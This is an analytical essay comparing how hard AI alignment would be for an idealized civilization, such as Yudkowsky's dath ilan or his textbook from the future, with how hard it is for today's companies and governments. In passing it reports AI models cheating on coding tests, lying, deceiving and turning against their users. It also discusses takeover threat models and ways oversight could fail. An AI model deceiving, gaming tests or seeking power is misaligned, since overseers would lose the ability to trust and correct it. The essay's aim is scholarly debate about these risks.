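# How hard AI alignment would be for an ideal civilization and how hard it is for the actual one

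## What it means to ask how hard alignment is, and for whom

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. This is easy for a chess program, because a programmer can write down exactly what counts as winning. It is much harder outside games. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, illustrates the problem with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then turned his food and daughter to gold. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, a December 2025 interview on The Diary Of A CEO, Russell said that almost any attempt to write down what people want from the future, precisely enough for a machine to act on, would be wrong. Companies do not write down the goals of current systems. They make vast numbers of small adjustments to a network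 with perhaps a trillion parameters until it behaves as they want, so they have not specified whatever objectives the finished system has and cannot simply look them up. In October 2026, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, in The Information, reported that OpenAI had scrapped a model it meant to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

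Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that progress has no reason to stop at the human level. Its example is the board game Go, where within a year programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Alignment matters most for superintelligence because people lose their usual means of catching mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers were still working "on easy mode", since they could read and understand what their models produced. Once they can't understand a model's actions on many tasks, Leike expects a lot of current methods to stop working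 as they do now. Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, which have no say in whether they continue to exist because a more intelligent species decides.

### The claim, and who holds it

Many people who worry about superintelligence think that a competent civilization would probably manage to align it, but that ours probably will not.

Russell comes close to saying both that alignment is achievable and that our civilization is not on course to achieve it. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Whitworth (2025) asked him about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year. Russell replied that they see no way to make an AI both superintelligent and safe, whereas he thinks "it can be done", by a long and narrow technical path that "we" are not following. On The Diary Of A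 CEO, he said more bluntly that the companies will build nothing resembling safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) unless governments force them to.

Russell's reason is competition. He told Fortune (2026) that he believes the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because rivals would take the company's place and investors would remove the executive. One of these executives told him privately that the best realistic hope was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, since only that would bring regulation. This is second-hand evidence from an unnamed person, and a company head has an obvious interest in describing restraint as impossible. But people inside the companies have said something similar under their own names. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, called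 for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, summarizes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own where necessary but cannot do the whole job alone. This is a weaker claim than Russell's, because it leaves a single company some room to act.

Russell's answers to a hypothetical question show that his pessimism is more about people than about the technology. An interviewer asked whether he would press a button that stopped AI progress for fifty years, and he said yes. He said he would not yet press one that stopped it forever, because there was still a decent chance of changing course. When the interviewer said he had to choose now or never, Russell wavered and said he would probably press it. His reason was the difficulty of getting the United States to regulate for safety,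 not a change in his view of the technical problem.

Leike agrees with the first half of the claim and is much more hopeful about the second. By January 2026 he was more optimistic than he had ever been. Anthropic had been testing its models with automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a third judges the result. By that measure, the models had become much better aligned over six months of 2025. Models acting as agents had sometimes turned against the people they worked for, and fairly simple changes to the training data had reduced this behaviour to essentially zero. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and the results cover only models that people could still check. He thinks the problem is solvable, but aligning systems well beyond human ability was, in his words, still "an unsolved problem", and if AI took over AI research, capabilities might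 improve so fast that little time would remain to solve it.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, puts the same thought in terms of effort. He has written that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", a remark quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The same article describes researchers who reject the claim's pessimism about the actual world. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, and the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Even then, in his view, the actual world will probably survive, though a 5 percent risk of extinction is still enormous.

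### What the word "hard" leaves out

How hard it is to sail across the Atlantic depends on who is sailing, what they have, how long they may take, and what counts as success. A trained crew with a sound boat, good charts and a season to prepare will very probably arrive. Five novices who set out across the same ocean tonight in a leaking boat, because a rival crew is leaving in the morning, will very probably drown. The definition of success matters because arriving alive is easier than arriving by a deadline with the cargo dry.

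"How hard is alignment?" leaves the same things unspecified, and people who seem to disagree about the answer have sometimes just made different assumptions about them. The comparison fails in one respect, because crews have crossed the Atlantic many times and anyone can look up how trained ones fare. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so an estimate of how a better-prepared civilization would do rests on argument and analogy.

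The standard of success is the easiest of the gaps to overlook. On The Diary Of A CEO, Russell started from the risks that societies accept elsewhere. The best nuclear plants keep the chance of a meltdown near one in ten million per year, and asteroids pose an extinction risk of very roughly one in 500 million per year. He settled on one in 100 million per year as a tolerable chance of extinction from AI, compared it with the 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has given, and concluded that AI systems must become "millions of times safer". That multiplier is not reliable, because Amodei's figure is not an annual rate and Russell himself calls such figures seat-of-the-pants guesses. He gave Whitworth a smaller multiplier, between 100,000 and a million. The choice of threshold still matters a great deal, because a civilization that reduced the risk of extinction to one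 percent would meet most people's idea of "probably survives" while falling far short of Russell's standard.

Russell has also narrowed what he means by success. In October 2026 he told The Information that perfect alignment, with machines that know exactly what people want and help them get it, is unattainable, and that he regrets having introduced the term in 2014. The Ukrainian site InternetUA carried his remarks in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). They need not contradict his statement, less than a year earlier, that "it can be done", if safe superintelligence requires only good enough control and not a perfect match with what people want. He objects to fixing a powerful system's objective correctly in advance and then leaving it to run, which is the Midas problem again. The safe systems he has worked on would have no purpose except to further human interests,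 and would let people switch them off. He still wants governments to certify models before release, much as they certify airliners.

Leike changes the target in another way. He writes that his team's job is to build a model about as good as humans at alignment research, and trustworthy enough that people would rather leave the research to it than do it themselves. The team would not align superintelligence directly. People could check the model's work because it would be in their own field, and if humans could in principle work out how to align superintelligence, so could the model. This makes the immediate task much easier than the final one, but the final one then depends on the model. A reader commenting on Leike's post objects that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make separate mistakes, while many copies of one model may all make the same subtle mistake and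 leave nobody to notice it. The argument that the model can do whatever humans can do therefore needs the further premise that a research community of near-identical minds would be as good as a human one at finding its own errors.

### Different things "difficult" can mean

Even when the actor and the standard are fixed, problems can be difficult in different ways. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment*, a page from a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, lists several. The mildest problems have a straightforward solution that somebody still has to carry out. The next mildest are easy for anyone who sees them coming, but their early forms can be fixed without a general solution. A project without foresight therefore patches what it can see, and the patch fails later on a more capable system.

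Other problems can be solved with extra work, but the work is slow and inconvenient. Arbital's example is the security of computer operating systems. Making one more secure is possible, but it adds rather more than five percent to development time and requires people willing to put up with many small inconveniences. Even for the same technical task, the harm from such a delay can depend on how many developers are competing. A developer with no competitors could delay without harm, but in a race the delay gives an advantage to whoever skips the safety work. If even a careless AGI project needs enormous resources, perhaps five leading projects would have to coordinate, and distrust among them becomes extremely dangerous. If a careless project needs few resources, dozens or hundreds of groups could try it. Getting all of them to act carefully would be impossible, and developers who take safety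 seriously would have to keep their methods secret, since publishing would help careless developers get ahead.

The list also includes problems that look simple to solve in principle but where something may well go wrong. A project must either spend substantial extra time making sure or accept some chance that its solution contains what the page calls "a land mine". Other problems ought to be solvable, but nobody has yet found how. These may need new research and perhaps genius, or serial time, meaning years of thinking in which each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people does not speed it up. The hardest problems look unsolvable with any realistic amount of effort, and a sensible project designs its AI to avoid them.

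Almost every entry depends on something an actor can have or lack: foresight, patience, rivals who can be trusted, a person of rare talent, or an early start. Even the last entry depends on what effort is "realistic", and a company with a product due in spring will judge that differently from a world that can wait a century. The shortages are also not interchangeable. Money buys a good deal of testing, but it helps much less with a concept that needs thirty years to mature, and not at all with a danger that nobody on the project has thought of.

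### Three questions that people run together

One question is whether alignment is possible at all, meaning whether any method exists for building a superintelligence that reliably does what people intend. Another is whether some actor better placed than we are would find and use such a method. A third is whether the companies, governments and researchers now building or regulating advanced AI will do so.

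If actual actors succeed at alignment, then it is possible, but its being possible implies almost nothing about whether they will succeed. A safe design might exist that even a patient and united civilization could not find, because finding it would take more failed attempts than anyone would survive. Or a patient civilization might find it easily while competing companies never look for it. Technical arguments bear on whether alignment is possible, but a forecast about actual actors also requires a view on investors, elections and relations between the United States and China, about which a computer scientist may know no more than anyone else.

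Confusing the two questions leads to mistakes in both directions. Someone who hears Russell say that safe AI can be built may take comfort, although he is appalled by how companies are going about it. Someone who hears that everyone will die may conclude that alignment research is pointless. Russell invites this reading when he describes Yudkowsky and Soares as seeing no way to make superintelligence safe. But *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote with Bensinger and others, makes its prediction of extinction conditional on researchers building superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. It adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. Yudkowsky has also imagined a textbook from the future that would make the technical job manageable. Much of their disagreement with Russell concerns how far present knowledge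 falls short.

A reference actor is the person, project or civilization, real or imagined, whose chances of success someone uses to say how hard a problem is. An idealization is an advantage they assume it has over actual actors, such as more time, knowledge, caution or coordination. The trained crew is a reference actor, and its training, boat and free season are idealizations. Russell mainly idealizes coordination. He imagines a world much like the present one, except that governments make every developer prove its systems safe, so no company has to restrain itself while its competitors do not. Other writers change far more, and some do not mention what they have changed.

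The cases that follow are six published attempts to say how hard alignment is: Yudkowsky's textbook from the future; dath ilan, his fictional civilization; a checklist for an adequate AI project; a scale that runs from the steam engine to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science; the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's division between the technical problem and civilization's competence in handling it; and Greenblatt's risk estimates at five levels of political will. Each assumes a different reference actor, some invented and some close to today's companies and governments, so comparing them can show how much of an answer comes from the problem and how much from the actor.

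## The textbook from the future and a hundred years of retries

Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, but he does not think alignment is impossible. His best-known argument, *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), is a numbered list of reasons to expect that the first sufficiently powerful AI will kill everyone. MIRI revised it in May 2025, shortening the final part but keeping the passage on how hard he thinks alignment is. He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He also does not claim that the list contains any difficulty that ordinary human science could not solve with a century and unlimited retries. His complaint is that we don't have the textbook, the century or the unlimited retries.

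### How a simple idea can go unnoticed

Yudkowsky uses an episode from the history of neural networks to suggest what such a textbook might contain. A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed formula called the activation function, and sends the result to the next layer. For the first decades of the field, most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is another activation function, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

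The choice of activation function matters because of how networks learn. Training starts from the error at the output and works backwards, calculating how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. This quantity is the gradient. To reach an early layer, it has to pass back through all the later ones, each of which multiplies it by the slope of the activation function. *Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning* (2018) explains that the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. Ignoring the weights, which also multiply the gradient, ten layers of sigmoids therefore shrink it at least a million times, and the early layers get almost no information about how to improve. The gradient shrinks even more when a unit's input is far from zero in either direction, because the slope then falls towards zero, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out.

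A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for positive inputs, so multiplying the slopes of ten active units still gives 1. For negative inputs its slope is 0, so an inactive unit passes no gradient back. According to *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), as many as half the hidden units in a deep ReLU network may output exactly zero, but different inputs activate different units, and the gradient can travel through the active ones. A ReLU is also quicker to compute.

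Part of the reason it took so long was taste. Early networks were inspired by the brain, and *Dive into Deep Learning* says that people liked the sigmoid because it resembled a neuron that fires either fully or not at all. Biology could have led them to the ReLU instead, since Glorot and colleagues, whom *Machine learning with neural networks* credits with suggesting ReLUs, started from a model of real neurons. The sigmoid's defect was also easy to tolerate, because networks of a few layers trained well enough and only deeper ones had trouble. As late as 2015, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Smile Recognition* described the ReLU as a recent proposal.

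The sigmoid was a little more workable than Yudkowsky's comparison implies. In *Regularization and Reparameterization Avoid Vanishing Gradients in Sigmoid-Type Networks*, Ven and Lederer (2021) traced vanishing gradients to large individual weights and to effects across layers. They found that two simple remedies, regularization (discouraging large weights) and rescaling, worked in practice. Understanding why the old method failed would therefore have helped, as switching to a new one did.

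Yudkowsky expects people to face the first dangerous AI with "metaphorical sigmoids", meaning complicated and fragile methods, while simple and robust ones exist but nobody has found them. The history of sigmoids shows that able people can overlook a one-line improvement for decades, especially when the old method fails only at a scale they have not yet reached. It is not evidence that alignment has such improvements waiting to be found. *AGI Ruin* even gives a reason to doubt that it does, arguing that general intelligence has a fairly simple core which training tends to find, and that alignment has no such core. Simple alignment methods could still exist, because future engineers might know simple ways to build in what training would not find unaided. But the six-month figure is still a guess, since the textbook it depends on does not exist.

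### Knowledge, time and retries

Researchers could establish that ReLUs were better by training networks with and without them, and a network that failed to learn harmed nobody. Yudkowsky's second thought experiment gives alignment researchers the same freedom to test ideas and fail. Every time an AI destroyed the galaxies, people would go back four years and try again, and within a hundred years they would find out which bright ideas worked. If each attempt takes four years, a century allows only about twenty-five, so the thought experiment does not seem to require unlimited retries.

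Having a finished textbook, having a long time to work and being able to retry after failure are three separate idealizations, although Yudkowsky tends to grant the last two together. The textbook is presumably what a civilization would write at the end of its century of failures. Whoever inherits it can succeed in six months because other people have already made the mistakes.

A civilization with a century but only one attempt would be in much more danger than one that could retry. Yudkowsky says that having only one try, even with unlimited time, would be a terrible threat to humanity by historical standards, and so would facing a deadline, even with unlimited safe retries. He also says that many worlds better prepared than ours would die anyway. So he is not using the textbook to argue that alignment would be easy for any patient civilization.

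He leaves the researchers unchanged. The textbook falls into *our* hands, and the science that succeeds after a century is "merely human". Nobody becomes cleverer, more honest or better at cooperating, even though he complains in the same essay that AI developers take less care than engineers building a bridge. Almost anyone might learn caution from a hundred years of retries, but readers would learn it from a textbook only if they believed it and followed the inconvenient chapters as well as the useful ones, which the thought experiment assumes they would.

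### One try, against a deadline

The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI capable enough that it would kill everybody if it were misaligned. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system able to design microscopic machinery, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. Developers can learn a great deal beforehand from weaker systems, but not from the catastrophe itself, and he says that practically all of the real lethality comes from this.

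Much of the list explains why practice on weaker systems might not be enough. Developers have to train AI where mistakes are survivable and then rely on the results where they are not, and some problems may not exist until an AI is dangerous. A weak system has no real opportunity to overpower its makers, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. Yudkowsky also estimates that about half of alignment problems will appear only after an AI starts to act more aligned than it is. This rests on his admitted guess that such deception appears about midway in the order in which the problems arise.

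The deadline comes from other developers. He supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. If all the major companies held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

Rivals also make the technical task harder. A developer without rivals could build something weak and harmless and stop there, but Yudkowsky argues that when there are rivals, the first careful developer must use its AI to prevent everyone else from building a lethal one. He called this a "pivotal act" in 2022, and the revision calls it a "pivotal use". His usual example is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, which he doesn't recommend but uses to show how powerful the system would have to be. Anything that powerful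 is dangerous if misaligned. If governments could stop the rivals by ordinary means, nobody would have to align such a system so soon, and the first alignment task would be much easier.

### What he would accept as success

Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AI that did its pivotal job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He does not ask for proof of safety or for a machine that shares all human values. His pessimism is more severe because he thinks we are on course to miss even this standard.

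Yudkowsky believes that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from certain death to a real chance of survival, and that a little more effort would then bring the risk below 5 percent. He gives no detailed argument for this, and it matters a good deal when other people set different limits on acceptable risk. He would consider an AI with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone a triumph, but even spread over a century, that risk would be about 50,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year.

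The higher standard probably also calls for different advantages. A good idea might turn near-certain death into decent odds of survival. But showing that a risk is as small as one in 100 million normally takes long experience with similar systems, including ones that failed, and a project with one try cannot have that experience. A textbook might therefore be enough for Yudkowsky's purposes but not for Russell's, unless it came with those systems' operating records.

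### The problem or the situation

If alignment is hard mostly because we get only one try, it might be an ordinary engineering problem that we face under terrible conditions.

This is a fair description of the deadline, which exists only because developers have rivals. It fits the single try less well. A lone developer with a century to spare would still get only one try, because a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. Better institutions cannot change that, so to that extent the single try is part of the alignment problem itself.

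How much a developer must take on trust at that moment depends on the size of the step it is taking. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every plan, theoretical or experimental, lacks critical feedback, and that people must therefore make the steps much smaller and learn to iterate on the full problem. A developer that can add a little capability at a time and spend a year studying each system takes smaller steps than one that has to match a competitor within months. Yudkowsky doubts that the steps can be small because he expects capabilities to jump and break several safeguards at once. Bensinger and colleagues likewise expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. If they are right, patience helps less than it seems to, and more of the difficulty comes from the problem itself.

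*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that we probably survive if the usual engineering cycle of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works for alignment. The worlds in which AI kills us are therefore generally those where the cycle fails. This argument is useful for deciding where to direct research, but it doesn't show how common such worlds are. It also gives too little weight to worlds where the cycle would have worked but a company in a hurry skipped it.

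### The reply that developers get many tries

Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job, rejects the premise that we get only one try at alignment. Transformer quotes him as writing that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because models need enormous capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. Each well-behaved model can then help supervise a slightly more capable successor.

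Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default*, offers evidence that today's methods work better than the older arguments predicted. He describes an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, then trained a model against it. Lying fell from 25 percent to 5 percent, and the detector kept working throughout, although nobody updated it. This is one result on one kind of lie, but it bears directly on the warning in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* that training against a detector of bad thoughts also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

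Leike's *Alignment is not solved* describes something close to retries in practice. Early in 2025, models that had undergone heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward) behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic. Later models improved so much that he says the memo "didn't age well", and he now expects safeguards to develop step by step along with the models. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is another example, since its tests found the fault before release.

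Learning from failure has weaknesses. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog has set out a plan for aligning early AGI by trial and error, without a deep breakthrough, but concedes that repeatedly using the same tests creates selection pressure that undermines them. Developers also need to hear about one another's failures. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #185* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose not to disclose an incident that preceded a better-known hack, and that knowing about it changes how one interprets the later events.

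Dalrymple's estimate, which fell from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, often appears alongside these arguments, but his main reason is different. He told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that current models have absorbed enough of human values from human writing to be "in the right basin", so further development will probably lead them towards good behaviour. He thinks specifying the rewards for an AI trained from scratch by reward alone would be almost impossibly hard. Garriga-Alonso's point about repeated failure is that developers get more attempts, while Dalrymple thinks success requires less precision than people feared, which would make the problem easier even for someone with a single attempt.

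By July 2026, when Dalrymple appeared on Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, his figure had fallen below 5 percent, from the seventies in 2022. Much of his evidence comes from long conversations in which he probes models for wisdom. He admits that he cannot pass this evidence on, so it gives other people little reason to adopt his number. He had told Vals that even 5–8 percent was unacceptable, although it would easily meet Yudkowsky's standard.

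### Whether the lessons carry over

The usual reply is that these successes come from models people could still check. Leike makes the point himself, and Greenblatt told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives the fullest version. Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thought most current models were pretty well aligned. But researchers could correct them because a person could read a record of what a model had done and recognize bad behaviour. Once the work is too complex for that, developers will need what he calls "one-shotting alignment", a training process they can trust without being able to tell whether it has succeeded.

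In *AGI Ruin*, no one can learn from a failure because everyone is dead. Hubinger's version also leaves only one try, since everyone may be alive and well but learn nothing from a failure they have not noticed. Smooth progress and high capital costs are an answer to the sudden takeover Yudkowsky describes, but they help much less against a fault no one can see. Having AI do the checking may not help either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that automated alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even if the AIs doing it were not trying to sabotage anything.

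Garriga-Alonso replied that models too weak to take over are also too weak to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. Nobody has seen them plotting there to take over the world, he argued, and he asked why they would suddenly start. A reader of his post answered that a weak chess program does not aim for good endgames because it cannot yet tell which ones are good, but it begins to aim for them once it can. Power-seeking might likewise appear once a model is good enough at planning to recognize that power is useful. Garriga-Alonso thought that models already knew enough for the idea to occur to them if they cared about such things, but he conceded that nobody yet knows what AGI will be like.

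The early evidence had little bearing on the danger Hubinger fears most. In early 2024 he put the chance that scaling up the initial training on text would cause catastrophic misalignment at 5–10 percent. By late 2025 this had not happened, and he had cut the figure to 1–5 percent. He had given a 20–25 percent chance that rewarding AI for success at long real-world tasks would produce agents that seek power and hide it. In late 2025 he still found this danger the most worrying, because developers had done so little of that training. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly concludes that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10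 percent.

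## Dath ilan, a fictional civilization given 97 percent odds

Unlike the textbook from the future and the hundred years of retries, which leave people as they are, Yudkowsky's fictional world of dath ilan has different people. He introduced it on April Fools' Day 2014, in a post where he claimed to be an average person from there who had found himself in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body, and he has since set hundreds of pages of fiction in it. He thinks dath ilan would be far more likely than we are to solve the alignment problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a post from April Fools' Day 2022, where Yudkowsky wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Dath ilan's chance of solving it is supposedly 97 percent or more, though the source of that figure needs some care.

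The reference page *dath ilan* describes a world with a billion people, one government and technology about level with Earth's or slightly behind. Its average IQ is 143, a level that roughly one person in 500 reaches on Earth. The average is so high because the government has for generations paid able and altruistic people to have more children. Schools teach everyone to reason well. A group called the Keepers gets much harder training of the same kind, handles ideas that are dangerous to know, and acts as a counterweight to the government.

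### What dath ilan does about AI

A few generations before the stories take place, the highest Keeper secretly goes to the nine leading legislators, and together they call a closed emergency session of the 324 representatives. The Keeper asks them to slow or halt several major technologies and to accept far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered allowing. About a fifth of the world's ablest people, present and future, would pretend to burn out or retire and then work on a hidden project under maximum security. The representatives agree without hearing the full reasoning, since explaining it before there was any way to contain the information would add to the danger.

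The project has to solve alignment and hold back computing until it has done so. The narrator of the 2014 post remembers that computer development stalled about ten years before he left. In the later stories, the Keepers also work through prediction markets, where people bet on the consequences of policies and the government takes the prices seriously. Policies the Keepers bet against mostly don't happen. When somebody proposes teaching children more computer science, for example, the Keepers bet that people will later vote it a bad idea, and do not explain why.

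The public hears nothing about AGI. The authorities have even hidden the old books and closed off the old cities so that nobody knows the world's history. But schools teach ideas that alignment researchers need, such as why a measure becomes misleading once people optimize for it. The 2014 narrator suspects that dath ilan's leaders publicized some of the mathematics of self-modifying agents so that as many people as possible would check it.

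Even within the fiction, the 97 percent is a forecast, because dath ilan has not aligned a superintelligence. The project is still running after several generations and has so far achieved a very long pause.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

The number first appears when Keltham, a dath ilani stranded in another world, is talking about death. He explains that only about a hundred people a year die for good in dath ilan. Everyone else goes into cryonic storage, preserved at low temperature until somebody can revive them. Prediction markets give a 97 percent chance that they will eventually come back. Keltham would find that ridiculous for an event so far off if the Keepers weren't allowed to bet in those markets. They apparently think they could make thirty forecasts like it and be wrong once. The figure covers everything that has to go right, including the technology, the safety of the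 stored bodies and the survival of civilization.

A reader who collected the passages about AI in a forum post inferred that dath ilan must have at least a 97 percent chance of solving alignment. If nobody can be revived without an aligned superintelligence, this follows, since the chance of revival cannot then exceed the chance of alignment. Without that premise, the calculation is

P(revival) = P(revival with alignment solved) + P(revival without it),

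and the second term might account for nearly all of the total. Commenters pointed out that a careful civilization could refuse to build dangerous AI and learn to revive people by other means. In that case, 97 percent would be compatible with a chance of solving alignment below 1 percent. One of them did concede that the human brain is so complex that nobody could be so confident of revival without expecting some strong form of AI.

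The post reports that Yudkowsky confirmed the inference in a private message, but it quotes neither his reply nor the question. It says in one place that he confirmed the figure implies a chance above 97 percent, and in another that he thinks dath ilan would solve alignment in 97 percent of worlds. In the comments, the person who messaged him says only that he "seems to agree". This is a second-hand report that he accepted someone else's inference from a number his character gave for something different. It is good evidence that he thinks dath ilan would very probably succeed, but it is too indirect to distinguish 97 percent from 90.

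### Better worlds that die anyway

MIRI's revised *AGI Ruin* ends with a sketch of a surviving world. Key people in that world make it their own job to find flaws in their plans. Work on alignment started early there, and half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. Anyone who raises a possible threat to the whole planet gets either a plan for dealing with it or a reason why it won't happen. Yudkowsky writes that "a lot of those better worlds will die anyway", because the problem is difficult to solve on the first try.

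This is consistent with giving dath ilan excellent odds. Half of the world's new string theorists would be a small group, whereas dath ilan commits a fifth of its best minds for generations. The odds would have to improve enormously somewhere between these two levels of effort. Unfortunately, Yudkowsky doesn't say where, and anyone trying to improve the actual world would want to know how much improvement is enough.

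The 97 percent is harder to reconcile with his view that a single try would be terribly dangerous even with unlimited time, which is roughly dath ilan's position. A 3 percent risk of losing everything might well count as terribly dangerous. But on the forum post's interpretation, that 3 percent must also cover asteroids, supervolcanoes, and any future faction that decides to destroy the stored bodies, so the risk from AI would have to be even lower. He may have been thinking of people like us when he wrote about the single try. If so, he must believe that dath ilan's researchers are far better than ours at getting something right on the first try.

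### Which advantage does the work

Dath ilan has a united government, honest leaders, a well-kept secret, a warning that came generations early, no deadline and exceptionally able people. It has all of these advantages at once in the stories, so we can't tell from them how it would manage without one. The forum poster strongly suspected that coordination mattered more than research ability.

Several of the advantages matter because they provide time. An early warning lets the government act before anyone has a dangerous machine, secrecy keeps potential rivals from starting, and unity makes a halt apply to everyone. Honesty matters because the Keepers can steer the whole civilization without explaining themselves, and Keltham notices that they could keep doing so if they were corrupt. A dath ilan with dishonest Keepers would be just as well coordinated, and nobody outside the project could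 tell what it was building.

If having only one try is so dangerous even without a deadline, time alone cannot explain the 97 percent. The researchers also need to find their mistakes before they run the system that would make those mistakes fatal. The Keepers' most useful talent is therefore knowing how far to trust their own judgement. They are wrong in only one of every thirty forecasts about the distant future, which makes them unusually well suited to this task.

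One reader asked why a world whose average citizen resembles Yudkowsky should solve a problem that Yudkowsky has not solved. Another answered that much smarter people would do the work, since those three standard deviations above dath ilan's average would have an IQ of 188. Readers also disagreed about whether intelligence would make people cooperate. One argued that in United States drug approval, smarter officials would catch more errors in companies' applications, but smarter companies would hide them better, leaving patients no better off. Another replied that most such traps would disappear if ordinary citizens understood economics and could recognize when everyone loses by acting selfishly. If the drug approval argument is right, high intelligence doesn't explain dath ilan's unity, and Yudkowsky has added that unity as a separate idealization.

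Readers have found the secrecy particularly hard to believe. A company that makes faster computers normally drives its competitors out of business, so all the chipmakers would have to agree to hold chips back, and people would notice the agreement. One commenter thought dath ilan's talents were much better suited to telling everyone that powerful AI is possible and dangerous, and then not building it. Brennan's fan fiction *dark ilan* makes a comic plot out of how implausible the secrecy is. A former cheese inspector tells a Keeper that self-driving cars and trading algorithms are much bigger hints that a thinking machine is possible than anything in the hidden history books, and a tenth of the people at the secret laboratory had worked out the secret for themselves.

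Defenders of the original reply that plenty of dath ilani probably think of AGI, but that their upbringing leads them to take the idea quietly to a Keeper. That may be enough to keep the secret in a society that trusts its Keepers so much. The estimate probably does not depend on secrecy, because a government able to restrain computing for generations could presumably enforce an open ban as well. Secrecy also hurts the research, since outsiders cannot criticize a project they have never heard of.

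### What an author's estimate is worth

Yudkowsky writes what readers call rational fiction, in which events are mostly supposed to be what would really happen given the premise. The 97 percent is therefore some evidence that he thinks human beings, though unusually capable ones, could solve alignment on the first try without a textbook from the future.

It is much weaker evidence about alignment itself, because Yudkowsky invented the Keepers and decided how reliable they are. If an author stipulates that certain people are almost never overconfident, their confidence is justified in the story whatever the real problem is like. A civilization competent enough to solve alignment would solve it, but that is true whether alignment is easy or nearly impossible. When Yudkowsky took questions about dath ilan on Facebook, one reader complained that if people asked how it had overcome some problem,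 he often answered that its people were good at economics or coordination, so the problem never arose.

The resources he gives dath ilan are more informative than the percentage, because they show roughly how much effort he thinks would be enough, which is a fifth of the most capable people working for generations. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave a similar estimate outside fiction. He wrote in a statement for a US Senate forum that alignment would eventually be solved given a large, "plausibly multi-generational" research effort. This is vaguer than 97 percent but easier to defend, since it does not depend on imagined powers of judgement.

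### Becoming the better actor first

If a better civilization would probably succeed, one response is to become more like it before trying to align a superintelligence.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers would begin with institutions. One proposed legalizing prediction markets and showed how a bet could forecast even the end of the world. Bob gives Alice $50,000 now, and Alice pays back $200,000 in five years if the world still exists. Ignoring interest, Alice expects to gain only if she thinks the chance of survival is below 25 percent, so the terms people accept show how worried they are. Governments could then compare laws by their effect on the forecast. The obvious weakness is that Bob has to trust Alice to have the money in five years, and she has little reason to save it if she expects the world to end.

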